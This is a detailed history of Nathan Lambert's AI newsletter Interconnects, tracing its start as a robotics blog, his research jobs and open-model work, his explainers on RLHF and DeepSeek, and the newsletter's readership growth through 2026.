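# The history of Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter

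## From a robotics blog to Interconnects, 2020 to 2023

Interconnects is an email newsletter about how companies and research groups train AI models, the models they give away, and AI policy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains such models, founded it and runs it alongside his full-time job, currently as executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on advanced AI. The newsletter comes out one to three times a week and had more than 80,000 subscribers in August 2026, according to its home page.

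Lambert publishes the newsletter on Substack, a platform that gives writers a website, a mailing list and a way to charge for subscriptions. He makes some posts free and charges for others.

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Post-training is all the training that developers add afterwards to turn this predictor into a useful assistant. One part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Manning's *Introduction*, the publisher's overview of the first chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, links the method's rise to the moment when language models became widely used products and fluent text was no longer enough. An open model is one whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Lambert and others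 reserve "fully open" for models that also come with their training data and code.

Hardly any of this concerned him when he started the newsletter. He was a doctoral student who worked on robots.

### Democratizing Automation

Lambert entered the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2017, and his doctorate was in electrical engineering and computer science, according to *Nathan Lambert*, the author page at his publisher, Simon & Schuster. His background was in microscopic machines, lasers and batteries. In *My path into AI*, a May 2025 Interconnects essay, he recalls asking Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, two of Berkeley's best-known professors of robot learning, for a place in their groups. Both politely said no. In February 2018 his own adviser, Kris Pister, whose group worked on tiny robots, put him in touch with Roberto Calandra, a postdoctoral researcher with Levine who wanted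 to apply machine learning to those robots. A paper followed, then an internship at Facebook's AI laboratory in 2019 and another at DeepMind. Lambert graduated in early 2022 without a paper at any of the three leading AI conferences.

His field by then was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns which ones earn a higher numerical reward. The "RL" in RLHF is the same technique.

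Lambert had been blogging since February 2019, at first on Medium. In mid-2020 he started a Substack newsletter called Democratizing Automation. The earliest post in its archive is *Online courses, automating education, and digitalizing degrees*, and its contents date it to the first half of July 2020. Lambert mentions an email from Berkeley about 47 new COVID-19 cases in a week, compared with 23 in total before July. He also recommends the film of the musical *Hamilton*, which reached Disney Plus on 3 July, and the next issue discusses the mass hijacking of celebrity Twitter accounts on 15 July.

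That first post came out of the teaching that paid his way through graduate school. Berkeley's introductory AI course had moved online, and of about 190 students enrolled that summer, 120 attended the first lecture and 56 the fifth. Lambert wanted to know what the rest were doing. He went on to argue that software can automate the learning of a subject, but not education, which he described as a system. He thought a robot tutor could grade assignments and adjust the pace, but would do badly by students with learning disabilities or unusual ways of arguing, because its training data would come from diligent, conventional ones. He gave this as a reason for wanting to "democratize automation", and the early posts contain little other explanation of the name.

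The second issue, *Automating code, Twitter's hack(s), a robot named Stretch*, was the first to discuss language models, which later became the newsletter's main subject. Lambert had watched a video of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, writing code for web pages from two examples. He thought it was the first compelling demonstration of automated programming he had seen, and expected it to save designers a lot of time. He cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million, and noted that it had over 100 million times as many parameters as the small networks he used in his own work. He wanted to use it for robotics. He had asked OpenAI for access to test whether a language model could plan a move from a description of a game board, and he hoped people would one day be able to give robots tasks in words.

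In the same issue he explained why he chose Substack. He wrote that he had no large following to bring with him and was relying on consistent quality to build one.

Lambert had published eighteen posts by the end of December, roughly one every ten days. The largest group in Interconnects' *Sitemap* for 2020 is about robots, especially home robots and the companies trying to build them, with titles such as *Autonomy startups are such a mess* and *The uncanny world of robots at home*. Others covered recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next on a shopping or video site. Later in the year, Lambert turned to ethics and policy, with *Towards an Ethics for Roboticists* and a piece on the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easy to change only while its effects are still hard to foresee. He also wrote about climate change, a case study of Facebook, and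 an essay on why doctoral students are lonelier than pensioners.

*The stakeholders start to learn the stakes*, Lambert's predictions for 2021, is representative of the early Interconnects posts and is mostly about power. Lambert saw three concurrent public arguments: antitrust cases against the largest technology companies, proposals to regulate online platforms, and the dispute over AI ethics that Google had intensified by parting with the researcher Timnit Gebru. He expected them to merge into one argument about who should control digital systems, and he thought the news coverage would teach ordinary people how automation was going to affect them.

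He then asked how far along automation was. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. He was fairly sure the steep part was still a few years off, which left time to steer it. If it had already begun, people could do little but watch. He thought the pandemic was good evidence for the slower case, because a year in which human contact was dangerous should have filled shops with robots but had not. Robots require a large upfront investment, he explained, and companies whose revenue had fallen could not show such an expense on a quarterly report. He therefore predicted that robots would spread once the emergency was over.

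The narrower forecasts were that driverless taxis would run on fully mapped routes, though Tesla would not be the first to offer them, that smart speakers would be able to move about, and that reinforcement learning would advance in practical applications, perhaps in biology, while the theory stood still. Lambert spent two paragraphs on language models. He expected one with a trillion parameters and worried about deepfakes and mental-health chatbots. He also wrote that most people would interact with machine learning through language, and that using such systems would slowly change how people relate to one another. That passage has aged best since ChatGPT, though he did not develop the point much. The essay is wide-ranging and loosely argued, the work of a graduate student thinking aloud. Lambert judged this period more harshly in the 2023 year-end review of Interconnects, where he said he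 had spent years writing "pretty awful stuff" in order to learn to write clearly.

### The turn to language models

In May 2022 Lambert joined Hugging Face, which runs the main public website for sharing open models. By his own account, he did little of consequence there for the first seven months. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and many people wanted to know what RLHF was.

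Lambert and three co-authors, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla, answered on 9 December with Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Lambert wrote it in about a week. He recalled in *My path into AI* that before then he had heard of RLHF but had never implemented it or read a whole paper on it. There was no good blog post on the subject, so he wrote one, largely to teach himself. He doesn't mention his co-authors in that account, so it is hard to know how much of the expertise was theirs. Outside readers also helped, including one thanked in the acknowledgements for catching a technical error in the description of the training procedure.

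The explainer breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text. Next, annotators rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any text by how much people would like it. Annotators rank the outputs instead of scoring them because different people often give the same text different scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

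There is a catch in that last step. A model that chases the number alone may discover gibberish that happens to fool the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the original model:

r = r_θ − λ·r_KL

Here r_θ is the reward model's score, and r_KL measures how far the new model's word-by-word probabilities have moved from the old one's, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The factor λ sets the penalty's weight.

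After five years working on robots, Lambert would have found most of this familiar. In robotics, the "policy" is the program that chooses a movement based on sensor readings. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, which chooses the next word fragment from about 50,000 options based on the text so far. Lambert still thought of himself as a reinforcement-learning person and had to learn the language side. In 2025 he reported that the post had stayed near the top of search results for RLHF ever since, though he considered it badly out of date.

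According to the newsletter's own description, Lambert's writing went from a hobby to a weekly commitment soon after ChatGPT's release. In the 2024 Interconnects review, he explained that he kept to the schedule because he would easily lose track of what mattered in AI without a weekly piece to write.

The newsletter's subject changed along with its pace. The first two essays listed for 2023 in Interconnects' *Sitemap* are about robotics. One covers training four-legged robots, and the other asks whether robotics would see the steady gains from scale that language models had seen, which Lambert thought was not quite happening yet. He published *The RLHF battle lines are drawn* on 27 February, and later that spring wrote about GPT-4, reward models and the stress of working in AI. By December he had published eight posts on RLHF, more than on any other topic, and seven on open language models.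 He still wrote about robotics during the year, including Tesla's Autopilot, collisions involving Cruise's driverless cars and the field's general prospects.

### The new name

By April 2023, Lambert was sending out a newsletter about language models under the name Democratizing Automation. He announced the new name, Interconnects, in *The next chapter*. He said the old name was not very good branding and was not specific to what he was building.

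The new name comes from computer hardware. Developers train large models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that can do many calculations at once. A small model fits on one GPU, and for years a researcher could rent just one. The largest models and their training data are too big for any one machine, so engineers split the work across a cluster. The GPUs must then constantly exchange parts of the model's weights, batches of data, and pieces of the large arrays of numbers produced partway through a calculation. The hardware and software that carry this traffic are called interconnects.

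Interconnects, the links between chips, become a bottleneck because each GPU finishes its share of the work and then needs results from others before it can go on. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle, and buying more of them helps less than it should. Lambert wrote that half the engineers at the startups then setting up large clusters would complain about the interconnects if you bought them a beer, and that contracts worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake.

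Lambert saw AI research going the same way. While the field was small, its branches could work alone, like a model on a single GPU. Now they had to exchange ideas, "especially when they disagree". He gave the example of language-processing researchers, who had built the most capable action-taking models and so needed to talk to the reinforcement-learning specialists who knew how such systems tend to misbehave. A few years earlier the two groups had barely been in contact. The comparison fits the problem better than the solution, since an engineer can install a faster link, but two research communities need somebody who follows both. Lambert was proposing to do that job, as he had already done once with the RLHF explainer.

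Lambert also used the image to make a second point, that interconnects are a crucial detail few people outside the field ever see. He had dropped "democratizing" from the masthead, but he still wanted outsiders to know about such details so that "the stakeholders actually get to have a say". He had also used the word "stakeholders" in the title of his predictions for 2021.

Lambert announced the renaming between the issues of 12 and 26 April 2023, almost certainly in the week of 19 April. He told readers that the design work had left no time for a regular issue the week of the announcement. He was publishing on Wednesdays that month, and 19 April is the only Wednesday without an issue.

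### When the newsletter began

Interconnects can be dated from its renaming or from July 2020, when the publication began. Lambert renamed an existing newsletter rather than starting a new one, and the Interconnects archive still includes the posts about home robots.

Lambert began writing weekly in the winter of 2022–23, but his own accounts of the date differ. He subtitled his review of 31 December 2024 "Two years writing every week on AI", and a year later the same subtitle in Interconnects (2025) gave three years. Both imply a start at the end of 2022. But the subtitle of Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026) is "About 3 years since I started writing weekly", which implies mid-2023. The list of posts suggests a date in between. Only five appeared in the eight weeks before 27 February 2023, and issues did not come out nearly every week until the second half of March. Lambert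 may have decided in December to write weekly and needed a few months to manage it. He is imprecise about such figures elsewhere too, and has put his practice before the RLHF explainer at about three years, when February 2019 to December 2022 is nearly four.

The newsletter took the name Interconnects in April 2023. Of the possible starting dates, this is the closest to the one Lambert uses, at least in his annual reviews. He called 2023 "the first year of Interconnects", and his total of 55 posts for that year includes those he sent out as Democratizing Automation. His 2025 review links to the 2023 and 2024 reviews but to none earlier, although he had ended his first six months on Substack with a post called *2020: (half) year in review*.

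## The jobs behind the writing: Hugging Face, Ai2 and Trillium Labs

Since ChatGPT appeared, Lambert has mostly written about what he was working on at his job. The newsletter's core topics closely follow his research, according to *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, the Interconnects page for new readers. He wrote about RLHF while building RLHF tools at Hugging Face, and about reasoning models and fully open models while training them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. The newsletter in turn affected which jobs he would take and brought attention to his employers.

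### Hugging Face, 2023

The RLHF explainer of December 2022 was so widely read that Hugging Face decided Lambert should form a team to work on the subject. The company set up the team in January 2023 and called it H4, for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy", according to *Hugging Face has a two-person team developing ChatGPT-like AI models* (2023). H4 was to produce tools and recipes so that others could build chatbots like ChatGPT.

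Much of the work went into TRL, a library of code for post-training. Its first code dates from more than two years before Lambert joined the company, going by the dates in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). He says the team modernized the library, and in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* he says he helped "a bit". TRL has since grown to more than 75 training methods, and companies use it in commercial products.

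The team also made open copies of RLHF datasets and, in Lambert's words, "fumbled through some human data contracts" with firms that supply human annotators. It built what he calls the "first" leaderboard (the quotation marks are his), probably meaning the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that the newsletter lists among his best-known projects. H4 had another leaderboard based on human judgements, which Rajani (2023) showed in a conference talk. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain more points for beating stronger opponents.

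Lambert says he spent the first eight months of 2023 getting an RLHF pipeline to work. The newsletter turned to RLHF during the same months, so he was explaining the subject to subscribers at about the same time as he was learning it at work.

He enjoyed this for some months, but not for the rest of his time there. In his May 2025 career essay for Interconnects, he attributes this partly to a nine-hour time difference and smaller cultural differences. The other engineers on the small team were also "definitely out-contributing" him, and he thought the team could have had several times the effect with more engineers and the right managers. The team released Zephyr-beta, its best-known model from this period, after he left, but trained it on infrastructure he had helped build.

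### The 2023 job search

Lambert left Hugging Face in the second week of October 2023 and published *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)* on Interconnects the same week. In the first half, on the job market, he reported that OpenAI was offering top researchers base salaries of about $1 million, and that the best new PhDs could get packages of nearly $850,000, up from $500,000 to $600,000 before ChatGPT. Companies wanting to build language models far outnumbered the people who knew how, and hardly any of those companies still put open research first.

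The second half is about his own job search. He wanted a job that would let him keep learning about RLHF and was "open enough for me to continue Interconnects/podcasting". He ruled out founding a company or taking a minor role in a large one. He made little effort with OpenAI, which already had plenty of RLHF experts and looked to him like "no blog territory". He let his talks with Google DeepMind lapse. Cohere for AI and Meta's Llama team turned him down after on-site interviews. He got offers from Ai2 and from Mosaic, a model-training startup that Databricks had just bought, and verbal offers from Scale AI and Contextual AI. The Contextual job combined technical work and science communication, and he thought he might have taken it if the commute had been bearable.

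Lambert wrote the essay at the time, so it is good evidence that he chose employers partly for the newsletter's sake. Other factors also affected his choice. Two of the more open employers rejected him, and he worried that Mosaic would become less open under its new owner.

Lambert had not expected the job at Ai2. That summer he gave a tutorial on RLHF at a machine-learning conference in Hawaii, where he met Luca Soldaini, an Ai2 researcher. Soldaini told him the institute was hiring. Ai2 had a strong record in academic language research and was moving towards training its own large models. It seemed to Lambert that the institute had come late to RLHF and needed someone who understood it. He started on 30 October 2023.

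### Ai2 and its models

Lambert's first large project there was RewardBench, released in March 2024. RLHF depends on the reward model's scores, but there was no standard test of how good a reward model was. RewardBench uses prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and counts how often the reward model scores the better one higher. Lambert thought the need for such a test was so obvious that he spent three months expecting someone else to publish one first, but nobody did until about three months after his release. He later wrote a retrospective on the project in the newsletter.

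He used the same reasoning to pick other projects. In the Interconnects post *Why I build open language models*, published on his first anniversary at Ai2, he described his work as "white rice research", meaning that it was plain, useful and not especially novel. He thought Ai2 should build tests for any part of the process that lacked them, and that if closed laboratories were doing RLHF differently from academics, Ai2 should adopt their methods and publish them.

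Olmo is Ai2's family of fully open language models, and Lambert led the post-training. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a set of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, noted at the time that Ai2 releases the training data, the training process and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July, but it was late partly because the team took an opportunity to train a bigger model. Lambert published his essay on the release, *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, on 20 November.

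Lambert regards these models mainly as research infrastructure that other people can study to answer questions Ai2 would never get to. In September 2026, for example, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had used the open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, which outsiders can't do when a model's training data is secret.

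### From Tülu 3 to the essays

Tülu 3, part of Ai2's line of post-training recipes, is the best example of a work project that became a series of essays. In the summer of 2024, Lambert began gathering colleagues for what he called a "big frontier post-training project". The plan was to post-train the base model of Meta's Llama 3 in the open and produce a better assistant than Meta had made from it. Lambert mostly coordinated the work. He sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 while finishing Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, and won an internal award called "The Cat Herder".

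The paper appeared in November 2024 and introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ordinary RLHF needs a reward model because no program can determine whether a poem or a piece of advice is good, but a program can check the answer to a maths problem if the correct answer is known. In RLVR, the language model attempts the problem and receives a reward only if the program finds that its final answer is correct. This check replaces r_θ, the reward model's score, in the RLHF formula, so the language model can no longer raise its reward with gibberish that a reward model happens to score highly. However, RLVR works only for tasks whose results can be checked.

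In the anniversary essay, three weeks before the release of Tülu 3, Lambert wrote that open RLHF work had been, at worst, years behind the closed laboratories, that the best open preference dataset was over a year old, and that he had something new to share "very soon". He announced the release in an essay also called *Tülu 3*, which described how open groups had fallen behind. Many companies had doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF at all, and the doubt lasted longest among open groups, which couldn't afford to spend between $100,000 and $1 million on data.

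In December OpenAI previewed a service that let customers train its models by reinforcement learning against automatic graders. Lambert pointed out how close this was to Ai2's open RLVR work, according to the summary at Personal Learnings, a site that catalogues his essays. On 8 January 2025 he published *The state of post-training in 2025*. *Lessons from Nathan Lambert* quotes him as writing that post-training alone, his own speciality, was "nowhere near a complete enough lens" for studying how reasoning models are trained.

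Twelve days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model trained largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lambert published an explanation of the training recipe the next day, and it became one of the newsletter's most popular posts. He could presumably write it so quickly because he had spent the autumn working on a smaller version of the same method. A week after that post, he published an essay on why he expected reasoning models to do well beyond maths and code.

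Ai2 took much longer to respond. Lambert admits that it was "too slow to react to reasoning models" even though it had been doing similar work with Tülu 3. Olmo 3 arrived ten months after R1. The research had prepared him to understand and explain R1, and he could write an essay in a day, but a team needs most of a year to build a model.

### The case for writing in public

Lambert thinks all this worked because the leading laboratories stopped publishing much of their research around the time of ChatGPT, and many senior scientists went to work inside them and stopped talking about it. Public interest in AI was growing enormously, so attention went to the few researchers who still did relevant work and could discuss it. Lambert says that he and a few others of his generation grew into this "power vacuum", and that he would probably have gone unnoticed at a frontier laboratory.

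So the best employer for such a person is one that gains from the writing, and Lambert thinks Ai2 did. He argues that explaining is often harder than building, and that work nobody has heard of is worth almost nothing. In 2026, people told him they wouldn't have known about Ai2 without his writing. He called this overblown but partly true.

He also used the newsletter for hiring. In *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, from January 2026, he advertised for an engineer and a researcher to join his post-training team, and left applicants to find his email address as a small test. Public writing also counted in applicants' favour. He had helped recruit two recent colleagues, one of whom he knew from that person's blogs and online reputation, while the other had sent him a good email with blog posts attached.

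The weak point in the theory is that visible researchers are not necessarily good ones, and Lambert is fairly open about this. He wrote in the same essay that researchers who work in public benefit because people "often overestimate your technical abilities and output". His own best example concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to the reinforcement-learning step in RLHF that trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. Researchers published the method in May 2023, and Zephyr-beta and Ai2's Tülu 2 showed that it worked well on sizeable chat models. Chris Manning, a Stanford professor and one of the method's inventors, credited Lambert with "saving DPO", but Lambert says he had "little direct technical impact" on either model. He had left Hugging Face before it trained Zephyr-beta, and Ai2 was already training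 the largest Tülu 2 model when he arrived.

Lambert led RewardBench and organised Tülu 3, but part of his reputation comes from being close to other good work and talking about it. That makes his career a doubtful guide for others. The strategy works because few people follow it, and he began just as senior people were starting to say less publicly. A researcher who started a newsletter today would have far more competition, including from Interconnects.

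### Burning out

The theory also doesn't account for the hours the work takes. Lambert published *Burning out* in Interconnects on 25 October 2025, less than a month before Olmo 3 came out. He had rowed for Cornell as an undergraduate, on a team that won three championships in four years, and he compared training language models with training for a sport, though athletes know they have to rest. In both, the goals are distant, most of the work is tiny tasks, and you find out how you are doing only a few times a year, when you meet the competition.

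Lambert was not resting enough. He wrote that as he became more burned out over the next Olmo model, his writing got worse, and that he was also getting worse at spotting technical dead ends. His work had also changed. Around the launch of ChatGPT, a good post-training pipeline had two or three separate stages, which one or two people could manage. By 2025, teams were merging and re-sequencing many versions of a model, and his job was to guess where the next blockage would be. He also felt responsible for the wider discussion of open models, for which he had started the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models.

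He had made a similar complaint in April 2023, during the rush at Hugging Face, when he told readers he was swinging between the most motivated he had ever been and some of the closest he had come to burnout. *Professional Priorities in the Age of AI* (Didorosi, 2023) quoted the passage within the week. Yet when he left Ai2, he remembered being obsessed with work, but not so much that it harmed his sleep or general wellbeing. He doesn't seem to notice how hard this is to reconcile with his 2025 essay, which is probably more reliable because he wrote it during the crunch. His job gave him material for the newsletter, but near deadlines it also took the time and attention he needed to write well.

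### Leaving Ai2

On 2 June 2026, the day after his last day at Ai2, Lambert announced his departure in the Interconnects post *Farewell Ai2*. He wrote warmly about the institute, recalling that he was "just about a nobody" when he joined. He thought he often got more recognition than he deserved for the whole team's work.

His reasons for leaving are vaguer. After Olmo 3 he could see that changes were coming, and he never got another big post-training project started. He mentions a "rebuild" at Ai2 but doesn't describe it. The institute's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, also stepped down in 2026. Lambert noted this and other departures from open-model groups in an essay copied at Personal Learnings. He had come very close to taking an industry job himself in the preceding weeks, and didn't blame those who did.

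By now he was arguing for public science more for society's sake than for his own career. He argued that the public used to learn about new technologies from academics who had no product to sell, but that as researchers move into closed companies, people are left to hear about AI from an industry they distrust. He wanted to keep explaining the technology to the public as those academics had. He also wanted to improve fully open recipes for post-training, which were about as far behind the frontier as they had ever been and were falling further back, though he was not sure he would manage it in 2026.

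Ai2 has kept using the Tülu name. On 1 December 2026 it released DR Tulu 2, a small, fully open model that searches for information and writes research reports (Ai2, *Introducing DR Tulu 2*).

### Trillium Labs

In October 2026 Lambert launched Trillium Labs, the non-profit he now directs, to do open research on post-training. He had probably been planning it for some time, because Trillium Labs already had a Hugging Face page in May, when he was still at Ai2. The page listed one member and no public models.

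He explained the problem it is meant to address when he spoke at Cornell on 20 November. The talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), took its title from the subtitle of the Tülu 3 paper. Post-training used to be the cheap part of making a model, so academics and non-profits could still do it, but that is ending. Lambert showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, the share going to post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, while the share for the initial training on text falls from 67% to 7%. He compared open post-training now to initial training in early 2023, when it was moving out of most researchers' reach. He thought the problem could be solved, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

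Other open groups are having the same difficulty. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Marin, an open laboratory funded by a non-profit, worked on a model called Snowball. Feuer wrote that the open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what the frontier laboratories use, and that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning. Some newer companies deal with this by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams. Marin did neither, and by its own tests Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of its size, many of which are released without their data or code.

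Lambert also worries that researchers are neglecting important questions, including how developers give a model its personality, how to keep reasoning models from thinking longer than they need to, and how the results of reinforcement learning improve with more computing power. These questions could guide both Trillium's research and his future essays.

The new job is currently taking time away from the newsletter. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (30 November 2026), Lambert told subscribers that he had written less that month because he had been giving so many talks, for Trillium and for Interconnects. He shared the slides and recordings and promised to turn much of the material into essays.

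## How readership and formats grew, 2023 to 2026

Interconnects had fewer than a thousand subscribers at the start of 2023 and more than 80,000 by the end of August 2026. Nearly every figure for the years between comes from Lambert, who reviews the newsletter each December and tends to give round numbers.

| Date | Subscribers | Published that year | Page views that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | over 8,000 | 55 posts, 1 interview | over 100,000 in the best months |
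| End of 2024 | about 20,000 | 60 articles, 10 interviews, 5 roundups | over 1.2 million |
| End of 2025 | no count given; viewership "more than doubled" | 80 posts of all kinds | about 3.5 million |
| June 2026 | over 70,000 | | |
| August 2026 | over 80,000 | | |

The August count, from the home page of Interconnects, is the latest.

In his 2023 review in Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the number of subscribers had grown more than tenfold, to over 8,000, so he must have begun the year with about 800 or fewer. Over the previous two and a half years, Democratizing Automation had gained roughly one subscriber a day.

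Lambert's reviews differ on the size of his audience at the end of 2024. On 31 December 2024, he wrote in Interconnects (2024) that he had passed 20,000 subscribers. A year later, he remembered the audience at that point as "below 20K readers". The true number was probably close to 20,000, and he may not have meant quite the same thing by "readers" and "subscribers".

The 2025 review gives no subscriber count, but page views almost tripled that year. If the number of subscribers doubled, it reached about 40,000 by the end of the year, which is plausible given the 70,000 Lambert reported the following June.

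Readership grew much faster than output from 2024 to 2025. Lambert published 75 articles, interviews and roundups in 2024 and 80 in 2025. Average page views per post rose from about 16,000 to about 44,000, although the totals presumably include visits to older posts. Subscriber growth seems to have sped up in mid-2026. He added about 50,000 subscribers between the start of 2025 and mid-June 2026, or nearly 3,000 a month, and then about 10,000 more in ten weeks.

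### DeepSeek and January 2025

Lambert links the 2025 jump to his coverage of DeepSeek's models and his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, both in the first five weeks of the year.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose open model, on 26 December 2024, while much of the Western AI industry was on holiday. According to its technical report, the final training run took 2.66 million GPU hours, or 180,000 for each trillion of its 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). Meta had used 30.8 million GPU hours for the largest Llama 3 model. At about $2 an hour, DeepSeek's run cost roughly $5.5 million, and many people took this to be the price of building a model that could compete with OpenAI's.

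In the Interconnects essay *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published on 9 January, Lambert explained why the figure was not the full cost of developing the model. It covers one successful run. Laboratories first train thousands of small models to test ideas, and he thought DeepSeek's experiments had probably used two to four times as much computing as the final run. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the Tülu 3 recipe. Outside estimates of the chips DeepSeek could use ranged from the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and Lambert thought a large cluster of the newer H100s would probably cost over $1 billion to buy. DeepSeek also had to pay the report's 139 technical authors, and electricity for a big cluster could cost over $10 million a year. He estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million.

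That estimate is very rough. Lambert didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips, and he admitted he knew little about business costs in China. He also added a correction to the essay after a reader pointed out that DeepSeek's report had explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments from its figure, which the public had misunderstood.

The essay also covered DeepSeek's real savings. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek did part of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Because of US export controls, it used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, the interconnects that the newsletter is named after. Its engineers wrote their own communication software to make up for the slower links.

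DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and Lambert published *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) in Interconnects the next day. He wrote that research on reasoning models had until then had no founding paper, only blog posts that might be misleading. He wanted to explain the method and the questions it left open.

DeepSeek had first trained a trial model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. R1-Zero learned to reason but sometimes changed language partway through. DeepSeek used its outputs to start off R1, which it trained in four stages:

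1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand filtered R1-Zero outputs, to make the reasoning more readable.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on a large scale, using problems with checkable answers. Most of the learning came from the reward for correct answers, and other rewards kept the format and language consistent.
3. It fine-tuned the model on 800,000 selected outputs, 600,000 of them for reasoning and 200,000 for general use.
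4. It ran reinforcement learning again, mixing checkable problems with the reward models of ordinary RLHF.

Lambert could compare R1-Zero, which had gone through thousands of reinforcement-learning steps, with his own work on Ai2's Tülu 3 models, which normally went through hundreds. He also pointed out what DeepSeek had left out, above all the problems used in training. He thought other researchers would need open versions of these. He noted that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, about a twenty-seventh of the $60 OpenAI charged for its reasoning model o1, and he expected a price war.

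When the wider public discovered DeepSeek shortly afterwards, the main headline was the cost of training V3, according to SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debates*. SemiAnalysis called the "$6M" figure wrong and compared it to treating the cost of one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Lambert had made much the same argument before R1 was released, so his essay was already available when people looked for an explanation.

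Likes in Lambert's archive give some idea of the effect. The V3 essay has 128 and the R1 essay has 236, while a post about smart glasses published between them has 20. His 28 January essay on why reasoning models would generalize has 219, so the interest lasted at least a week after R1.

On 3 February Fridman released the episode, *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* (2025), which runs for 5 hours and 16 minutes. The other guest was Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. The three first spent about 48 minutes on V3, R1 and the low cost of training, the subjects of Lambert's two essays, then discussed export controls, Taiwan and data centres. The notes on the Lex Fridman Podcast page describe Lambert as an Ai2 researcher and "the author of a blog on AI called Interconnects", with a link.

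The effects of the podcast, the essays and the sudden demand for sensible commentary on DeepSeek can't be separated. One paid subscriber commented under the 2025 review that they had heard the episode at least four times and had ordered Lambert's book, although shipping it abroad cost more than the book. Fridman interviewed Lambert again in 2026, this time with the AI educator Sebastian Raschka. In *State of AI 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, Nathan Lambert, and Lex Fridman*, Raschka describes the interview as four and a half hours long.

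### The most-read posts of 2025

The V3 and R1 essays were the two most-read posts of the year, with 62,600 and 61,300 page views by 12 December. Nine others passed 50,000, including an essay on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking (59,000) and *Burning out* (57,800). The V3 essay had only about 22% more views than the eleventh most-read post, *The American DeepSeek Project* (51,400).

The eleven popular posts together account for less than a fifth of the 3.5 million page views, so the year's readership didn't depend on one or two hits. A large group of people probably opened most of what Lambert published, whatever the topic. They did prefer model reviews, since eight of the eleven posts are about a particular model, while Lambert counted only 19 posts on prominent model releases among the year's 80.

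I would be wary of reading much more into the narrow range than that.

The list stops at 50,000 views, so it shows little about how the other 69 posts did. The V3 essay had also been up for eleven months, and the Kimi essay for only five weeks. Lambert had about 20,000 subscribers when he published the V3 essay, so even if every one of them opened it once, two thirds of its 60,000 views came from other people or from repeat visits. By November, when he wrote about Kimi, regular readers could have supplied far more of a total that size.

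Page views are also a poor guide to who is reading. Lambert noted in the 2024 review that his posts on open-source strategy and policy drew fewer views than those on his other main subjects, but that policymakers read them. A report by the House of Representatives' AI task force cited Interconnects. By June 2026, he was dismissing views and likes as "vanity metrics" in the newsletter.

### From a synthetic voice to his own

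Lambert began offering audio versions of his posts in late 2023. The Interconnects podcast notes for that year's review describe the recording as "AI generated audio with Python and 11Labs", referring to ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech.

Lambert gave his reasons for expanding beyond text in the January 2024 post *Multimodal blogging*. He had settled on blogging years earlier and was "okay at it", but he thought most people preferred audio or video for technical commentary, and that text worked best for roundups and very detailed analysis. He also didn't want to depend on one platform. His model was Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, which lets subscribers get articles by email, text message or podcast.

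Lambert wrote four short programs to turn his essays into narrated videos. The first split an essay into parts, and the second sent the text to ElevenLabs with a clip of his voice to imitate. The third requested illustrations from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the fourth combined everything into a video, changing the picture with each paragraph. He published the code for other writers to use. His instructions, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *BlogCast* page, list costs of $22 a month for the voice and, for pictures at eight cents each, $2 to $8 per post.

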